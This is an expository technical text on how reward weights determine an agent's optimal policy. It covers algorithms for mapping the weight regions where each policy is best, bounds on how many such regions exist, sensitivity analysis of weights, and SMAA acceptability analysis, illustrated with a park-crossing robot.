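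Reward-decomposition bars can show how close a choice is, which the weights alone do not. Each bar gives the future reward of one type that the agent expects from an action. For the robot at r = 0.7, the bars would show penalties of 4 for steps and 2.8 for grass on route A, and 6 for steps and 0.7 for grass on route B. Adding them up gives totals of 6.8 and 6.7, so the choice is close. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* tested such bars and saliency maps, which highlight what the agent attends to, on 124 people in a simple strategy game. Only the two together gave a statistically significant improvement over no explanation in how well people understood the agent.

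Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, taught people by showing them behaviour instead of numbers. In one of their games, a delivery robot loses 3 points for mud and 1 for each action, and gains 3.5 for recharging. The robot first takes a two-action detour round mud, which shows that the mud penalty is at least twice the action penalty. In another layout it goes through the mud instead of taking a four-action detour, which shows that the mud penalty is at most four times the action penalty. Someone who has seen only the first demonstration can't predict what the robot will do when the detour is longer.

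The 206 participants were told what the features were but not their weights. One group watched a fixed series of demonstrations. A second group also took tests with feedback, and a third got further demonstrations and tests aimed at their mistakes. The median number of demonstrations and tests was the same in each group. Everyone then predicted the robot's path in six new layouts for each of two games. The pictures used arbitrary shapes and colours so that participants could not rely on their existing beliefs about mud.

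Average regret was 0.42 with the fixed series, 0.29 with tests and feedback, and 0.24 with the full method. The 43% drop from the first to the last was statistically significant, but the middle group did not differ significantly from either. Most of the gain came from the harder game, in which a robot could fetch a skateboard to reduce the penalty for moving. Regret there fell from 0.62 to 0.33. Over all groups, regret was 0.45 in the skateboard game and 0.18 in the delivery game. If Lee and colleagues scored the paths with weights scaled to length 1, as they did for teaching, each action in the delivery game lowers the reward by about 0.21, so average regret in that game was slightly less than the penalty for one wasted action.

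The three groups' ratings of how well they understood the robot did not differ significantly, although one group predicted its paths much better than another. Participants did rate the delivery game as easier to understand, so the ratings weren't meaningless. Lee and colleagues had no group that saw the weights, and participants predicted where the robot would go, not how close it was to going somewhere else. The predictions were also scored by regret, so a participant who picked the wrong side of a near tie would have lost very little.

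## Computing and counting the regions

Comparing every pair by hand is easy with four routes, but even a small problem can have over a million deterministic policies. Algorithms that find the regions therefore try to avoid examining most policies. Several use an ordinary solver, which finds the best policy for one weight vector, so their main task is choosing which weight vectors to solve for.

### Optimistic linear support

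Optimistic linear support needs a solver and the number of features. It returns one policy for each region, along with the weights at which regions meet. Roijers, Scharpff and colleagues (2014), in *Bounded Approximations for Linear Multi-Objective Planning Under Uncertainty*, describe it for weights that are not negative, which they scale to add up to 1. It works as follows:

1. Solve at the extremes, where one weight is 1 and the others are 0, and put the feature counts of the resulting policies on a list.
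2. For each weight vector, take the best return that any policy on the list achieves. Plotted over the weights, these returns form a surface of flat pieces, one per policy. The weights at the corners of this surface are the corner weights.
3. Solve at a corner weight. If the solver finds a policy with a higher return than the list's best, add it to the list and update the corners. Otherwise, cross that corner off.
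4. Repeat step 3 until no corners are left.

In the park, this takes five solves:

| Solve | Weights (steps, grass) | r | Lowest cost on the list | Lowest cost the solver finds | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | – | 4 | A |
| 2 | (0, 1) | No limit | – | 0 | C |
| 3 | (4/9, 5/9) | 5/4 | 4 | 3.22 | B |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.4) | 2/3 | 4 | 4 | A or B |
| 5 | (0.25, 0.75) | 3 | 2.25 | 2.25 | B or C |

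The first two solves find A and C, which tie at r = 5/4. Solving there finds B, which ties with A and with C at two new corners. Solving at those corners finds no better route, so the algorithm stops with three routes and boundaries at r = 2/3 and r = 3. It never finds route D because the solver returns only optimal routes.

Checking the corners is enough because of a theorem in Cheng's 1988 thesis. Over any range of weights where a single policy is the best on the list, the list's best return is linear. The true best return V is convex, so the gap between them is also convex. A convex function on an interval is largest at one of the ends, and the ends are corner weights (or extremes, which the algorithm has already solved). So if the gap is zero at every corner, it is zero for all weights.

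The algorithm is "optimistic" because it first tests the corner with the largest possible improvement. After two solves, the only known limits are that every route has at least 4 steps and at least 0 cells of grass. A route with exactly 4 steps and no grass would cost 1.78 at the corner between A and C, so the list could be up to 2.22 too expensive there. After B joins the list, the possible improvement is at most 0.56 at the corner between A and B and 0.44 at the corner between B and C, so the algorithm tests the first corner next. If the designers stopped before that test, the best route on the list would cost at most 0.56 more than the best route in the park, for any weights adding up to 1.

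Each solve either adds a policy or crosses off a corner. With two features, N regions have N − 1 boundaries, so the algorithm normally needs 2N − 1 solves. Ties at the extreme weights can add a few more. For example, when steps have a weight of zero, the solver might return a 30-step lap around the park instead of C, and the algorithm would need an extra solve to find C.

The number of corners limits the method when there are many features. With three features, there are at most about twice as many corners as regions, but with four features, the number of corners can grow with the square of the number of regions.

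The other limit is that the solver has to be exact. Roijers and colleagues developed a version for solvers that guarantee a return within a fraction ε of the best. An approximate solver can return policies that are not optimal for any weights, so this version recomputes all the corners each time it adds a policy. It also adds an allowance for the solver's error to its optimistic estimates. For every weight vector, the final list contains a policy whose return is within the same fraction ε of the best. If the solver has no such guarantee, the algorithm can only pick corners at random and gives no bound on its list's error.

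They tested both versions on road maintenance, where contractors schedule jobs that may overrun and the two features are cost and traffic delay. On 12 small problems, the exact version took 40 minutes on average and 3.5 hours at most. The approximate version took about a minute with 10 seconds per solve. It solved a third of the problems optimally, but its lists had 4.5 policies on average, against 9.25 for the exact version. With 20 seconds per solve, the average rose to 5.7. An approximate list can therefore give nearly the best return for all weights and still miss many of the regions, since a policy that is only slightly better than its neighbours is easy to miss.

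### Convex hull value iteration

Optimistic linear support runs a complete solver many times. *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria* (Barrett and Narayanan, 2008) instead changes the solver to handle all weights in a single run.

Value iteration, a standard solver, stores one number for each state and action, an estimate of the optimal action value. It repeatedly replaces each number with the immediate reward plus γ times the best number available in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. For a fixed state and action, Barrett and Narayanan store a list of feature counts instead of a number. Their update is

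list(s, a) = φ(s, a) + γ × (average over next states s′ of the corners of all the lists in s′)

The algorithm finds the corners by combining the lists for all actions in s′ and dropping every entry that is not best for any weights. To average two lists, it averages every entry of one with every entry of the other, because the agent can follow a different plan in each next state. It then drops every entry that is not best for any weights again.

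Suppose that the robot crosses the first park and then the second, where it can either go over the lawn (4 steps and 4 cells of grass) or take the clean route (5 steps and no grass). The algorithm starts with these two entries at the gate of the second park. It adds each of them to the counts of the four routes through the first park, which gives eight totals. Only four are optimal for some positive r:

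| First park | Second park | Steps | Grass cells | Optimal for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lawn | 8 | 8 | r up to 0.25 |
| A | Clean | 9 | 4 | r from 0.25 to 2/3 |
| B | Clean | 11 | 1 | r from 2/3 to 3 |
| C | Clean | 14 | 0 | r of 3 or more |

The first park has two boundaries, the second has one, and the combined journey has three. With two features, the numbers of boundaries for consecutive choices add up.

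The algorithm needs the full model of the decision problem: all states, actions, transition probabilities and feature values. It gives a list of the best policies from every state. An agent that has these lists can change its behaviour as soon as someone changes the weights, without planning again. An observer can also use the lists to narrow down an agent's weights, by keeping only those for which each observed action is optimal.

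If each list has n entries and there are d features, every update takes up to about n^(2⌊d/2⌋) times as long as in ordinary value iteration, where ⌊d/2⌋ is d/2 rounded down. For lists of ten entries, that is a factor of 10,000 with four features and a million with six. Faster methods exist for two or three features, and Barrett and Narayanan expect the extra work to be manageable with five or fewer. They also suggest leaving out weights that make no sense, such as negative ones. Each weight whose sign the designer can fix halves the work of finding corners, on average. The lists can be longer during the run than at the end, because the algorithm may have to track short-term plans that later turn out to be useless.

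Their first example is a guinea pig that chooses between four stashes of hay and carrot, one of which is never the best choice, like route D. In the second example, an agent collects two resources on a grid and brings them home. On two cells, an enemy attacks with a probability of 10%, and the agent loses what it is carrying and restarts from home. The features are attacks and the two resources, and γ is 0.9. If the agent dislikes attacks and likes both resources, six policies are optimal for some weights. Two of them differ only in whether the agent crosses an enemy cell once or twice on its trip to the first resource.

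### Moving from one region to the next

The regions fill the space of weights without gaps, so an algorithm can start in any region and reach all the others by crossing boundaries. Oh and Kim call their version geometric traversal. It takes the full model and a bounded set of possible rewards, described by linear inequalities. It returns every policy that is strictly best for some reward in the set, and which regions touch.

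The algorithm finds the optimal policy for one reward and writes down Ng and Russell's inequalities for that policy, one for each single change of action. For each inequality, it then uses a linear program (a search for numbers that satisfy a set of linear inequalities) to look for a reward that breaks this inequality by at least a small amount δ, satisfies all the others and lies in the allowed set. If there is one, the algorithm finds the optimal policy for it, adds that policy to the list if it is new, and later repeats the process for that policy's region. If there isn't, nothing lies across that boundary, and the algorithm moves on to the next inequality.

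Suppose the traversal of the first park starts at r = 1, where B is optimal. Breaking the inequality against A requires r to be below 2/3, and keeping the inequality against D requires r to be at least 1/2. A value such as 0.6 satisfies both, and solving there gives A. In the same way, a value above 3 gives C. Breaking the inequality against D would require r to be both below 1/2 and at least 2/3, which is impossible, so the algorithm skips that solve. The searches from A and C lead only back to B. In total, the traversal takes nine small linear programs and five solves.

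The traversal algorithm solves at most (states) × (actions) linear programs per region, and their size doesn't depend on how many regions it has already found. The total time therefore grows in proportion to the number of regions. Regan and Boutilier's earlier method, πWitness, also searches for rewards under which a new policy is optimal, but its linear programs contain a constraint for every policy found so far, so they take longer to solve as the search goes on. In Oh and Kim's tests, the traversal algorithm was faster than πWitness by orders of magnitude.

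If δ is too large, the traversal can miss thin regions. When no reward in the neighbouring region breaks the inequality by as much as δ, the linear program may have no solution, and the traversal doesn't cross into that region. In the park, with the weight on steps fixed at 1, a traversal that starts at A with δ above 1 would stop there and report a single region.

Oh and Kim also wrote a faster version that draws random straight lines through the set of rewards and visits only the regions along each line. Finding where a line leaves a region takes simple algebra and no linear program. On problems with about 10,700 regions, it found about 840 of them in 33 seconds. Using only those regions brought the worst-case regret of a robust plan within 1% of the value based on all the regions.

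#### Searching among single changes

Li and colleagues use the one-state rule for neighbouring regions to avoid both the repeated solving and the linear programs that look for new weights. Their search needs the full model, and every state has to be a possible starting point. It runs the solver once, for an arbitrary positive weight vector, and puts the resulting policy in a queue. For each policy in the queue, it then does the following:

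1. Compute the feature counts of every policy that differs in exactly one state, and discard those that another of them dominates.
2. Find the corners and faces that the remaining points form around the current policy.
3. Keep the faces that are best for some strictly positive weights, and add their corners to the queue if they are new.

Li and colleagues prove that the faces that meet at a policy are the same whether we look at all policies or only at its one-state neighbours, so the local step is reliable. They also prove that if the Pareto front has more than one corner, an edge on the front joins each corner to another, so the search can't get stuck.

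Crossing the first park in the morning and back in the evening, when the grass is slightly taller, gives 16 policies. A search that starts with A both ways finds that, as r rises, the evening route changes to B first, then the morning route to B, then the evening route to C, and finally the morning route to C. That makes five regions. The search computes the counts of nearly every policy in this small problem, but of only a tiny fraction in larger ones.

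The output includes the faces as well as the corners, which helps if the agent may randomise. With two features, a designer can find the rest of the front by connecting neighbouring corners with straight lines. With three or more, the corners alone don't directly show which mixtures are dominated by other policies. In one of the paper's examples, which has only four states, a corner and a single edge are on the front, but none of the larger faces around the corner are.

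For N regions, S states and A actions, the search needs one solver run and about N × S × (A − 1) policy evaluations, plus the geometry. Li and colleagues compare this with the N solver runs they attribute to optimistic linear support, and argue that planning takes far more computation than evaluating a policy. For each region, though, the search replaces one solver run with S × (A − 1) evaluations. Policy iteration, a common solver, often needs only a few evaluations before it stops, while a problem with 8 states and 7 actions has 48 neighbours to evaluate. But optimistic linear support also runs the solver at corners that turn out to be boundaries, and with four features there can be many such corners.

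In Li and colleagues' experiments with four features and 5 or 8 states, the running time of optimistic linear support rose sharply with even small increases in size, while the neighbour search stayed manageable. In another test, with three features and up to seven actions, the neighbour search found every face of the true front when compared with a method that lists all the policies. These problems are very small, and Li and colleagues leave unknown models to future work. With estimated transitions, errors in the counts could make a wrong neighbour look like a corner.

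### When the planner is a black box

A warehouse robot's planner may be a program that takes weights and returns a path, with no list of states to search. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2019) work with such a planner in *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions*. A facility operator draws rules on a map, such as one-way roads, speed limits and areas to avoid. The robot may break a rule if this saves enough time. Each rule has a weight, in units of time, and the planner returns the path that minimises travel time plus the penalties for broken rules. The operator doesn't know the weights but can say which of two paths is better.

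One way to find the regions, sometimes called equivalence regions, is to draw many weight vectors, run the planner on each and group the vectors that give the same path. This gives a list of paths with some example weights for each, but not the exact boundaries of the regions.

To choose a question, the robot gives each region a probability and asks the operator about the pair of paths whose comparison should rule out the most probability. An earlier method chooses questions that rule out the largest volume of weights. In 180 simulated trials with up to 52 rules and 30 questions each, the method based on regions identified the operator's path in 70% of trials, and the earlier method in 40%. Wilde and colleagues attribute the difference to the very different sizes of the regions, which mean that a question can rule out a lot of volume without ruling out many paths.

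Differences in size also cause the main problem with sampling, which is that it can miss small regions. If a region takes up a share v of the space that the samples come from, n independent samples miss it with probability (1 − v)ⁿ. In the park, if the two weights add up to 1 and we draw the weight on grass uniformly between 0 and 1, the regions of A, B and C have shares of 40%, 35% and 25%. Ten samples then miss C's region about 6% of the time. A thousand samples miss a region with a share of 0.1% 37% of the time, and they almost always miss one with a share of one in a million.

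Van Moffaert, Brys and Nowé (2014), in *Efficient Weight Space Search in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, measured how many policies are missed when weights are sampled. They changed the treasure values in Deep Sea Treasure so that each of the ten policies has a region of weights where it is optimal. With two features, sampling 1,000 random weight vectors found eight of the ten on average. When they added a third feature, a penalty for depth at every step, one policy became optimal for 95% of the weights. Testing a grid of about half a million weight vectors, with steps of 0.001, then found only seven policies.

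Their own method is a tree search over the weights. It finds the optimal policy at each corner of the weight space, then repeatedly splits any cell whose corners have different optimal policies and solves at the new points. Other cells need no splitting because the regions are convex, so a policy that is optimal at every corner of a cell is optimal everywhere inside it. With two features, the search found all ten policies in under 100 solves, whereas optimistic linear support with an exact solver would need about 19. With three features, it again found all ten but took many more solves.

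The tree search never finds a boundary exactly, so it can keep splitting the cells around one forever. Each split adds one new point when there are two features, five when there are three and 19 when there are four. With ten features, it would add 19,171. The learning algorithm used as the solver sometimes stopped too early when the weights were near a boundary and returned the wrong policy.

Convexity also helps with plain sampling, because if the planner is exact, any undiscovered regions must lie between samples with different optimal paths or outside the sampled range.

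Prior knowledge about the weights can help a designer choose where to sample, but concentrating the samples can increase the error elsewhere. Roijers and colleagues tested a sampling method on the maintenance problems, once with five samples spread over all weights and once with all five where cost mattered more than traffic. With 10 seconds per solve, concentrating the samples reduced the average error in that half of the range from 0.068 to 0.057, but raised the error over the whole range from 0.061 to 0.141.

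The factory robot has to sample regions because finding the complete set is intractable. Wilde and colleagues prove that even counting the regions is at least as hard as counting all the paths between two points in a network, a problem with no known efficient algorithm. In the proof, every connection in the network gets its own rule. For any path, setting the weights on its connections to zero and every other weight to the total travel time of the whole network makes that path better than all the others, so each path has a region. Wilde and colleagues' guarantee that the robot eventually learns the right path assumes that it has the complete set of regions. If the operator's region is missing from the sample, the robot never proposes the path the operator wants.

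### How many regions there are

A problem can't have more regions than deterministic policies, which gives a limit of (actions)^(states). Actual numbers are usually much lower. Oh and Kim report these averages for random problems, with 5 to 10 problems of each size:

| States | Actions | Reward dimensions | Regions | Deterministic policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 | 2 | 30.5 | 1.5 × 10¹¹ |
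| 32 | 5 | 3 | 716.4 | 2.3 × 10²² |
| 64 | 5 | 3 | 1,252.2 | 5.4 × 10⁴⁴ |
| 64 | 5 | 4 | 10,696.8 | 5.4 × 10⁴⁴ |

Doubling the number of states from 32 to 64 squared the number of policies but less than doubled the number of regions. Adding a fourth reward feature multiplied the number of regions by 8.5, so the number of features seems to matter more than the number of states, at least in random problems. The counts cover only a bounded set of rewards, and a wider set could contain more regions.

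#### Shortest paths with one changing weight

The best-understood case is the shortest path through a network where each connection has a cost of aλ + b, with a and b fixed and λ varying. The park fits this description, with r as λ, a as the grass on each piece of path and b as its steps. The graph of the lowest-cost path's cost against λ consists of straight segments that meet at bends, and each segment corresponds to a region.

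For a network with n junctions, there are at most n^(log n + O(1)) pieces, where O(1) is a quantity that stays below a fixed limit as n grows. Researchers usually credit this bound to Gusfield (1980). Gajjar and Radhakrishnan (2018) outline a proof in *Parametric Shortest Paths in Planar Graphs* for networks arranged in layers of n junctions each.

Every path from start to finish passes through one of the n junctions in the middle layer. The best path through a given middle junction consists of the best first half and the best second half, and the numbers of boundaries in the two halves add, as they did for the two parks. So if each half has at most F pieces, the best path through this junction has fewer than 2F. The n middle junctions together therefore give at most 2nF different paths. Each path can be cheapest on only one interval, because its region is convex, so there are also at most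 2nF pieces. This means the limit grows by a factor of 2n each time the number of layers roughly doubles. A single layer has at most n pieces, so 2ᵏ − 1 layers have at most ½(2n)ᵏ. For example, three layers of four junctions have 64 paths but at most 32 pieces. A path through n junctions needs at most n layers, so k is about log₂ n, and the bound follows.

The bound grows faster than any fixed power of n but more slowly than an exponential such as 2ⁿ. For n = 64, its leading term n^(log n) is about 69 billion, while a network of that size without loops can have 4.6 × 10¹⁸ paths. The bounds cited in *A Survey of Exact and Approximation Algorithms for Linear-Parametric Optimization Problems* (2025) rule out an exponential number of solutions for shortest paths, although the survey also says that the number can be exponential in the size of the network. For linear programs in general, Murty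 proved that the best solution can change exponentially many times as one number varies, as *Two-phase algorithms for the parametric shortest path problem* (2010) notes.

In 1983, Carstensen constructed networks with n^(Ω(log n)) pieces, meaning at least n raised to some constant times log n, so Gusfield's bound can't be improved by much. Mulmuley and Shah simplified her construction in 2001 and showed that it works even when the numbers a and b are only about (log n)³ binary digits long. Each step of the construction multiplies the number of junctions by a constant and the number of pieces by n. After about log n steps, the network is still of moderate size but has n^(Ω(log n)) pieces.

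Unlike most maps, these networks have many crossing connections. A planar network can be drawn on paper with no crossings, and Nikolova conjectured in 2009 that planar networks have only polynomially many pieces. Gajjar and Radhakrishnan tried to prove this but found that it is false. They drew the dense parts of Mulmuley and Shah's network with straight lines and put a new junction wherever two lines crossed. These junctions could create unwanted shortcuts by letting paths turn, so they distributed the cost of each connection along its line in a way that gives any path that turns a much higher cost than one that goes straight. The resulting planar networks still have n^(Ω(log n)) pieces, and so do undirected planar networks and square grids.

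Correa and colleagues showed that series-parallel networks, which are built by joining smaller networks end to end or side by side, have far fewer pieces, at most a constant times n. Joining two such networks either way at most adds their numbers of pieces. In the layered networks, paths through different middle junctions reuse the same connections, so the count can multiply.

An even simpler reason the park has few regions is that each time r rises past a boundary, the robot switches to a route with at least one fewer grass cell. If the best route for very small r crosses G grass cells, there are at most G + 1 regions for positive r, however many routes the park has. In the first park G is 4, so there can be at most five regions, and there are three. This argument works only if counts are undiscounted, moves always succeed, and all grass cells count the same. It doesn't rule out the networks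 with many pieces, because their numbers a are far larger than n.

With three features instead of two, boundaries become lines in a two-dimensional picture, and the boundaries of one choice can cross those of another, so the numbers of regions for two consecutive choices can multiply instead of adding up. For shortest paths whose costs depend linearly on three weights, Gajjar and Radhakrishnan prove that there are at most n^((log n)² + O(log n)) regions. Their method fails for four or more weights, and they leave open whether a similar bound holds in that case.

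## Sensitivity analysis: how far the weights can move

A designer who has already chosen the weights may need to know only how far they can move before the optimal behaviour changes, not the full map of regions. Operations researchers call this sensitivity analysis and have several tools for it, which differ mainly in how many weights can move at once.

Suppose the robot's weights are 1 on steps and 1.5 on grass. The total penalty is then 10 for route A, 7.5 for B, 9 for C and 9.5 for D, so the robot takes B.

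### One weight at a time

The simplest tool changes one weight and keeps the others fixed. B is optimal when the grass weight divided by the step weight is between 2/3 and 3. If the step weight stays at 1, the grass weight can therefore be anywhere from 0.67 to 3. If the grass weight stays at 1.5, the step weight can be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.25. These intervals are allowable ranges, and people often state them as changes from the present weights:

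| Weight | Present value | Allowable decrease | Allowable increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 1 | 0.5 (50%) | 1.25 (125%) |
| Grass | 1.5 | 0.83 (56%) | 1.5 (100%) |

Anyone who rounds the limits should round them inwards. A lower limit of 0.66 for grass would be wrong, because at 0.66 the robot takes A.

Standard software for linear programs prints ranges of this kind, and a decision problem can be written as a linear program whose variables are the frequencies of the actions. But Oh and Kim point out that the software analyses the reward of each state and action separately, so its ranges don't describe the exact region. The ranges can also mislead a designer who works with weights, because one weight affects many rewards at once. If each route is a single action, the software reports that A's cost can fall by 2.5, from 10 to 7.5, before A is as good as B. Lowering the grass weight to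 0.875 cuts A's cost by 2.5, but it also cuts B's cost to 6.875, so the robot keeps taking B until the grass weight reaches 2/3.

Allowable ranges for the weights have a similar weakness, because each one holds only if the other weight stays fixed. Suppose the designers raise the grass weight to 2.25 and lower the step weight to 0.7. Both values are inside their ranges, but B's total penalty is now 6.45 and C's is 6.3, so the robot takes C.

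### Several weights at once

The 100 percent rule from linear programming guards against this. For each weight that changes, divide the change by the allowable change in that direction, then add up the fractions. According to the *Encyclopedia of Operations Research and Management Science* (2013), under *Hundred Percent Rule*, the solution stays optimal if the total is at most 100%. In the example, the grass weight uses 50% of its allowable increase and the step weight uses 60% of its allowable decrease. The total is 110%, so the rule does not guarantee that B stays optimal. If the designers lower the step weight only to 0.8, the total is 90% and the robot still takes B.

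The rule works because regions are convex. The weights (0.8, 2.25) are a weighted average of three weight vectors:

- (1, 3), where the grass weight is at its upper limit, with a share of 50%
- (0.5, 1.5), where the step weight is at its lower limit, with a share of 40%
- (1, 1.5), the present weights, with the remaining 10%

All three lie in B's region, so their average does too. The same argument works for any number of weights.

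The behaviour can stay the same even when the total exceeds 100%. Scaling both weights together never changes the route, but doubling them uses 80% of the allowable increase for steps and all of it for grass, a total of 180%. In the park, the rule is exact when the two weights move in opposite directions, because both limits then come from the same competitor. For example, lowering the step weight and raising the grass weight each lead to a tie with C. When both weights rise, the rule is too cautious, because the limit for steps comes from A and the limit for grass from C. The rule also becomes stricter as the number of weights grows. If ten weights all move by the same fraction of their allowable changes, the rule guarantees the same behaviour only up to a tenth of each.

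The exact joint range is the region, which for B is the set of weights with 3w₂ ≥ 2w₁ and 3w₁ ≥ w₂, where w₁ is the weight on steps and w₂ the weight on grass. The pair (0.7, 2.25) fails the second inequality, since 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 is less than 2.25. A designer can test any proposed weights this way, but in a larger problem the list of inequalities is long and hard to summarise.

Wendell (1985), in *The Tolerance Approach to Sensitivity Analysis in Linear Programming*, reduces the joint range to one number. This is the largest percentage by which all the weights can be wrong at once, each in its own direction, without changing the solution. In the worst case, every error favours the same competitor. If dᵢ is the difference between the two policies' counts of feature i, an error of 100% in every weight reduces the lead over that competitor by the sum of |wᵢdᵢ|. So

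tolerance = min over competitors of (lead ÷ sum of |wᵢdᵢ|).

B leads C by 1.5. The two differ by 3 steps and 1 cell of grass, which contribute 3 and 1.5 at the weights 1 and 1.5, for a sum of 4.5. Dividing the lead by this sum gives 33%. The same calculation gives 38% against A and 50% against D, so the tolerance is the smallest of the three, 33%. If the step weight falls by a third to 0.67 and the grass weight rises by a third to 2, B and C tie.

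Unlike the angle to the nearest boundary, the tolerance doesn't depend on the units of the features. If the designers count grass in tenths of a cell, the weight is a tenth as large and the difference in counts is ten times as large, so their product is the same. For the weights (1, 0.7), the tolerance is only 2.4%. Route B's tolerance is highest, at 36%, when the grass weight is √2 (about 1.41) times the step weight. A designer who wants route B and is free to choose the weights would do better with a ratio of 1.41 than with 0.7.

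However, a percentage tolerance doesn't allow a weight of zero to move at all, because any percentage of zero is zero. For example, the reward might have a feature for the side of the pond with a weight of zero. Changing that weight to 0.001 would settle the choice between routes B and E.

### Decision processes with uncertain rewards

*Sensitivity Analysis in Sequential Decision Models* notes that guidelines for medical models recommend sensitivity analysis, but that the standard methods would have to evaluate every possible sequence of decisions, typically trillions.

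*Parameter Imprecision in Finite State, Finite Action Dynamic Programs* (White and El-Deib, 1986) studies processes whose rewards are a constant plus a linear function of a parameter. The agent knows only that the parameter lies in some set, and learns nothing more about it once the process begins. The paper looks for every policy that is optimal for some value in the set, which means every policy whose region overlaps the set.

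Tan and Hartman (2011), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Reward Parameters*, point out that a decision maker can carry out only one policy. They therefore solve the problem for the estimated parameters and measure how far the estimates can be off before the resulting policy stops being optimal. As in Ng and Russell's list, they need only one inequality for each single change of action:

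c + b · ρ ≥ 0

Here c is the loss from changing the action at the estimated values, ρ lists the errors as fractions of the estimates, and b is how much each error adds to or subtracts from that loss. For a single uncertain parameter, the limits are the values of −c/b closest to zero on either side. For several, the tolerance is the smallest ratio of c to the sum of the absolute values of b's entries, as in Wendell's approach.

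Their example is a shop that can store up to three units of an item. In each period, customers want zero, one or two units, with equal probability. Each unit sells for $150, and costs $20 to make and $5 per period to store. The manager is unsure of the fixed cost of placing an order, estimated at $40, and the penalty for keeping a customer waiting, estimated at $100. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy is to restock to three units whenever fewer than two are left. The shop has 54 deterministic policies, but testing whether this one is optimal takes only seven inequalities.

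| What may be wrong | Errors that leave the policy optimal |
|---|---|
| Order cost only | −46% to +4% |
| Waiting penalty only | −3% to any increase |
| Both, by constant percentages | Up to 2% each |
| Both, by percentages that vary over time | Up to 1% each |

If the order cost is more than 4% too low, the shop should stop reordering when it has one unit left. If the order cost is more than 46% too high, the shop should still reorder, but only up to two units. Each parameter on its own has a wide range in one direction, but the joint tolerance is small because it depends on the narrower direction.

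Tan and Hartman's rounded figures are slightly too high. Their table gives a loss of 0.85 and effects of 19.6 and 30 for the critical change of action, so the joint tolerance is 0.85/49.6, or about 1.7%. If the order cost is 2% higher than estimated and the penalty 2% lower, the policy is no longer optimal. For errors that vary over time, the tolerance is about 0.9%. All of these margins are narrow because skipping a single order with one unit left reduces the expected discounted profit, about $858, by only $0.85.

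Errors that vary over time can be worse than constant ones because they may not cancel. When the shop has one unit left, ordering costs $40 now and saves later orders with an expected discounted cost of $20.40. If the estimated ordering cost is always wrong by the same percentage, the errors partly cancel, and the comparison depends on the difference of $19.60. If the true cost can be higher than estimated now and lower later, both errors make ordering less worthwhile, and the comparison depends on the sum of $60.40. Varying errors in the waiting penalty are no worse than constant ones, since the shop pays it in only one state, when a customer is already waiting. Tan and Hartman prove that the tolerance for varying errors is never larger than the tolerance for constant errors. For a given change of action, it is strictly smaller exactly when some parameter's effect is positive in one state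 and negative in another.

The same thing can happen in the park if the routes share no cells and the penalty in each cell can be off by its own percentage. With weights of 1 and 1.5, the tolerance then drops from 33% to 9%, because B's true total penalty could be 9% higher than calculated and C's 9% lower. A tolerance calculated for a few weights is therefore too large if the robot's errors in measuring the features vary from place to place.

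### Region shares

The tools so far start from one weight vector. Groups often can't agree on one, or don't want to state their preferences. Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen (1998), in *SMAA*, introduced stochastic multiobjective acceptability analysis for such cases. An analyst who uses it works backwards from the alternatives to the weights that would make each of them the best choice. The method gives three results for each alternative:

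- The acceptability index measures how wide a variety of weights supports the alternative. In the simplest case it is the share of the weight space that its region takes up.
- The central weight vector is the average of the weights in the region, and represents a typical supporter.
- The confidence factor is the probability that the alternative is best at its central weights when the data about the alternatives are uncertain.

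If the two weights in the park add up to 1 and all such pairs are equally likely, the acceptability indices are the shares from the sampling example. The central weight on grass, which is the weight a typical supporter gives it, is then 0.2 for A, 0.575 for B and 0.875 for C. If flooding adds two steps to B on one day in ten, C is slightly better than B at B's central weights on those days, so B's confidence factor is 90%.

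The shares depend on how the analyst spreads the weights:

| Spread of the weights | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every direction between the two axes equally likely | 37% | 42% | 20% |
| Weights add up to 1, every pair equally likely | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Step weight 1, grass weight uniform between 0 and 5 | 13% | 47% | 40% |
| Weights add up to 1, grass counted in tenths of a cell | 6% | 17% | 77% |

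The boundaries are the same in every row, and in the last row the list of possible rewards is also the same except for the units. A share is a probability, so it depends on a distribution over the weights, and no distribution is neutral. If the distribution comes from a survey of park visitors, the share of A is the fraction of visitors whose preferences favour A. If the distribution is only a convenient default, the share reflects that choice as much as the park, and we can't use it to tell which route is more robust.

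D's share is zero however the weights are spread, and A, B and C all have positive shares as long as the distribution covers every range of positive weights. Even in a region with a large share, a small change to the weights can change the optimal behaviour. The weights (1, 0.7), for example, lie in the region that is largest by angle, but only 1.3 degrees from its edge.

Counting only first places can also hide good compromises. *SMAA-2*, an extension of the method, considers every rank. Lahdelma and Salminen (2010), in *Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis (SMAA)*, present both as part of a family of methods for group decisions with uncertain or partly missing information. For the park, with weights that add up to 1, the ranks are:

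| Route | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10% | 6% | 44% |
| B | 35% | 32% | 33% | 0% |
| C | 25% | 18% | 2% | 56% |
| D | 0% | 40% | 60% | 0% |

Route A is the best for more weights than any other route, but it is the worst for 44% of weights. B and D are never the worst, although no weights make D the best. A committee that has to choose one route for people with very different preferences may care more about the last column than the first.

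### The best treatment for every weighting

Doctors face a similar problem, because patients differ in how they weigh the effects of a treatment. *Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions* (Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy, 2012) presents a method that learns from patients' records and covers all weightings at once. Its example is a decision aid for schizophrenia, where patients receive a sequence of treatments and the outcomes are symptom reduction, weight gain and quality of life.

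The method works backwards from the last treatment stage, where a regression predicts each outcome from the patient's characteristics, separately for each treatment. With ordinary least squares, the prediction for a weighted sum of outcomes equals the weighted sum of the predictions, so one fit per outcome covers every weighting. At the stage before, the regression also predicts the best result that the patient can achieve later. Like the best return in the park, this result is linear in the weights between kinks, with a kink wherever the best later treatment changes. The method therefore needs fits only at the kinks and can interpolate between them. With two outcomes, the weightings form a line that the kinks cut into intervals. With three, they form a triangle, which the algorithm cuts into smaller triangles. Lizotte and colleagues also show how to identify treatments that are never the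 best choice.

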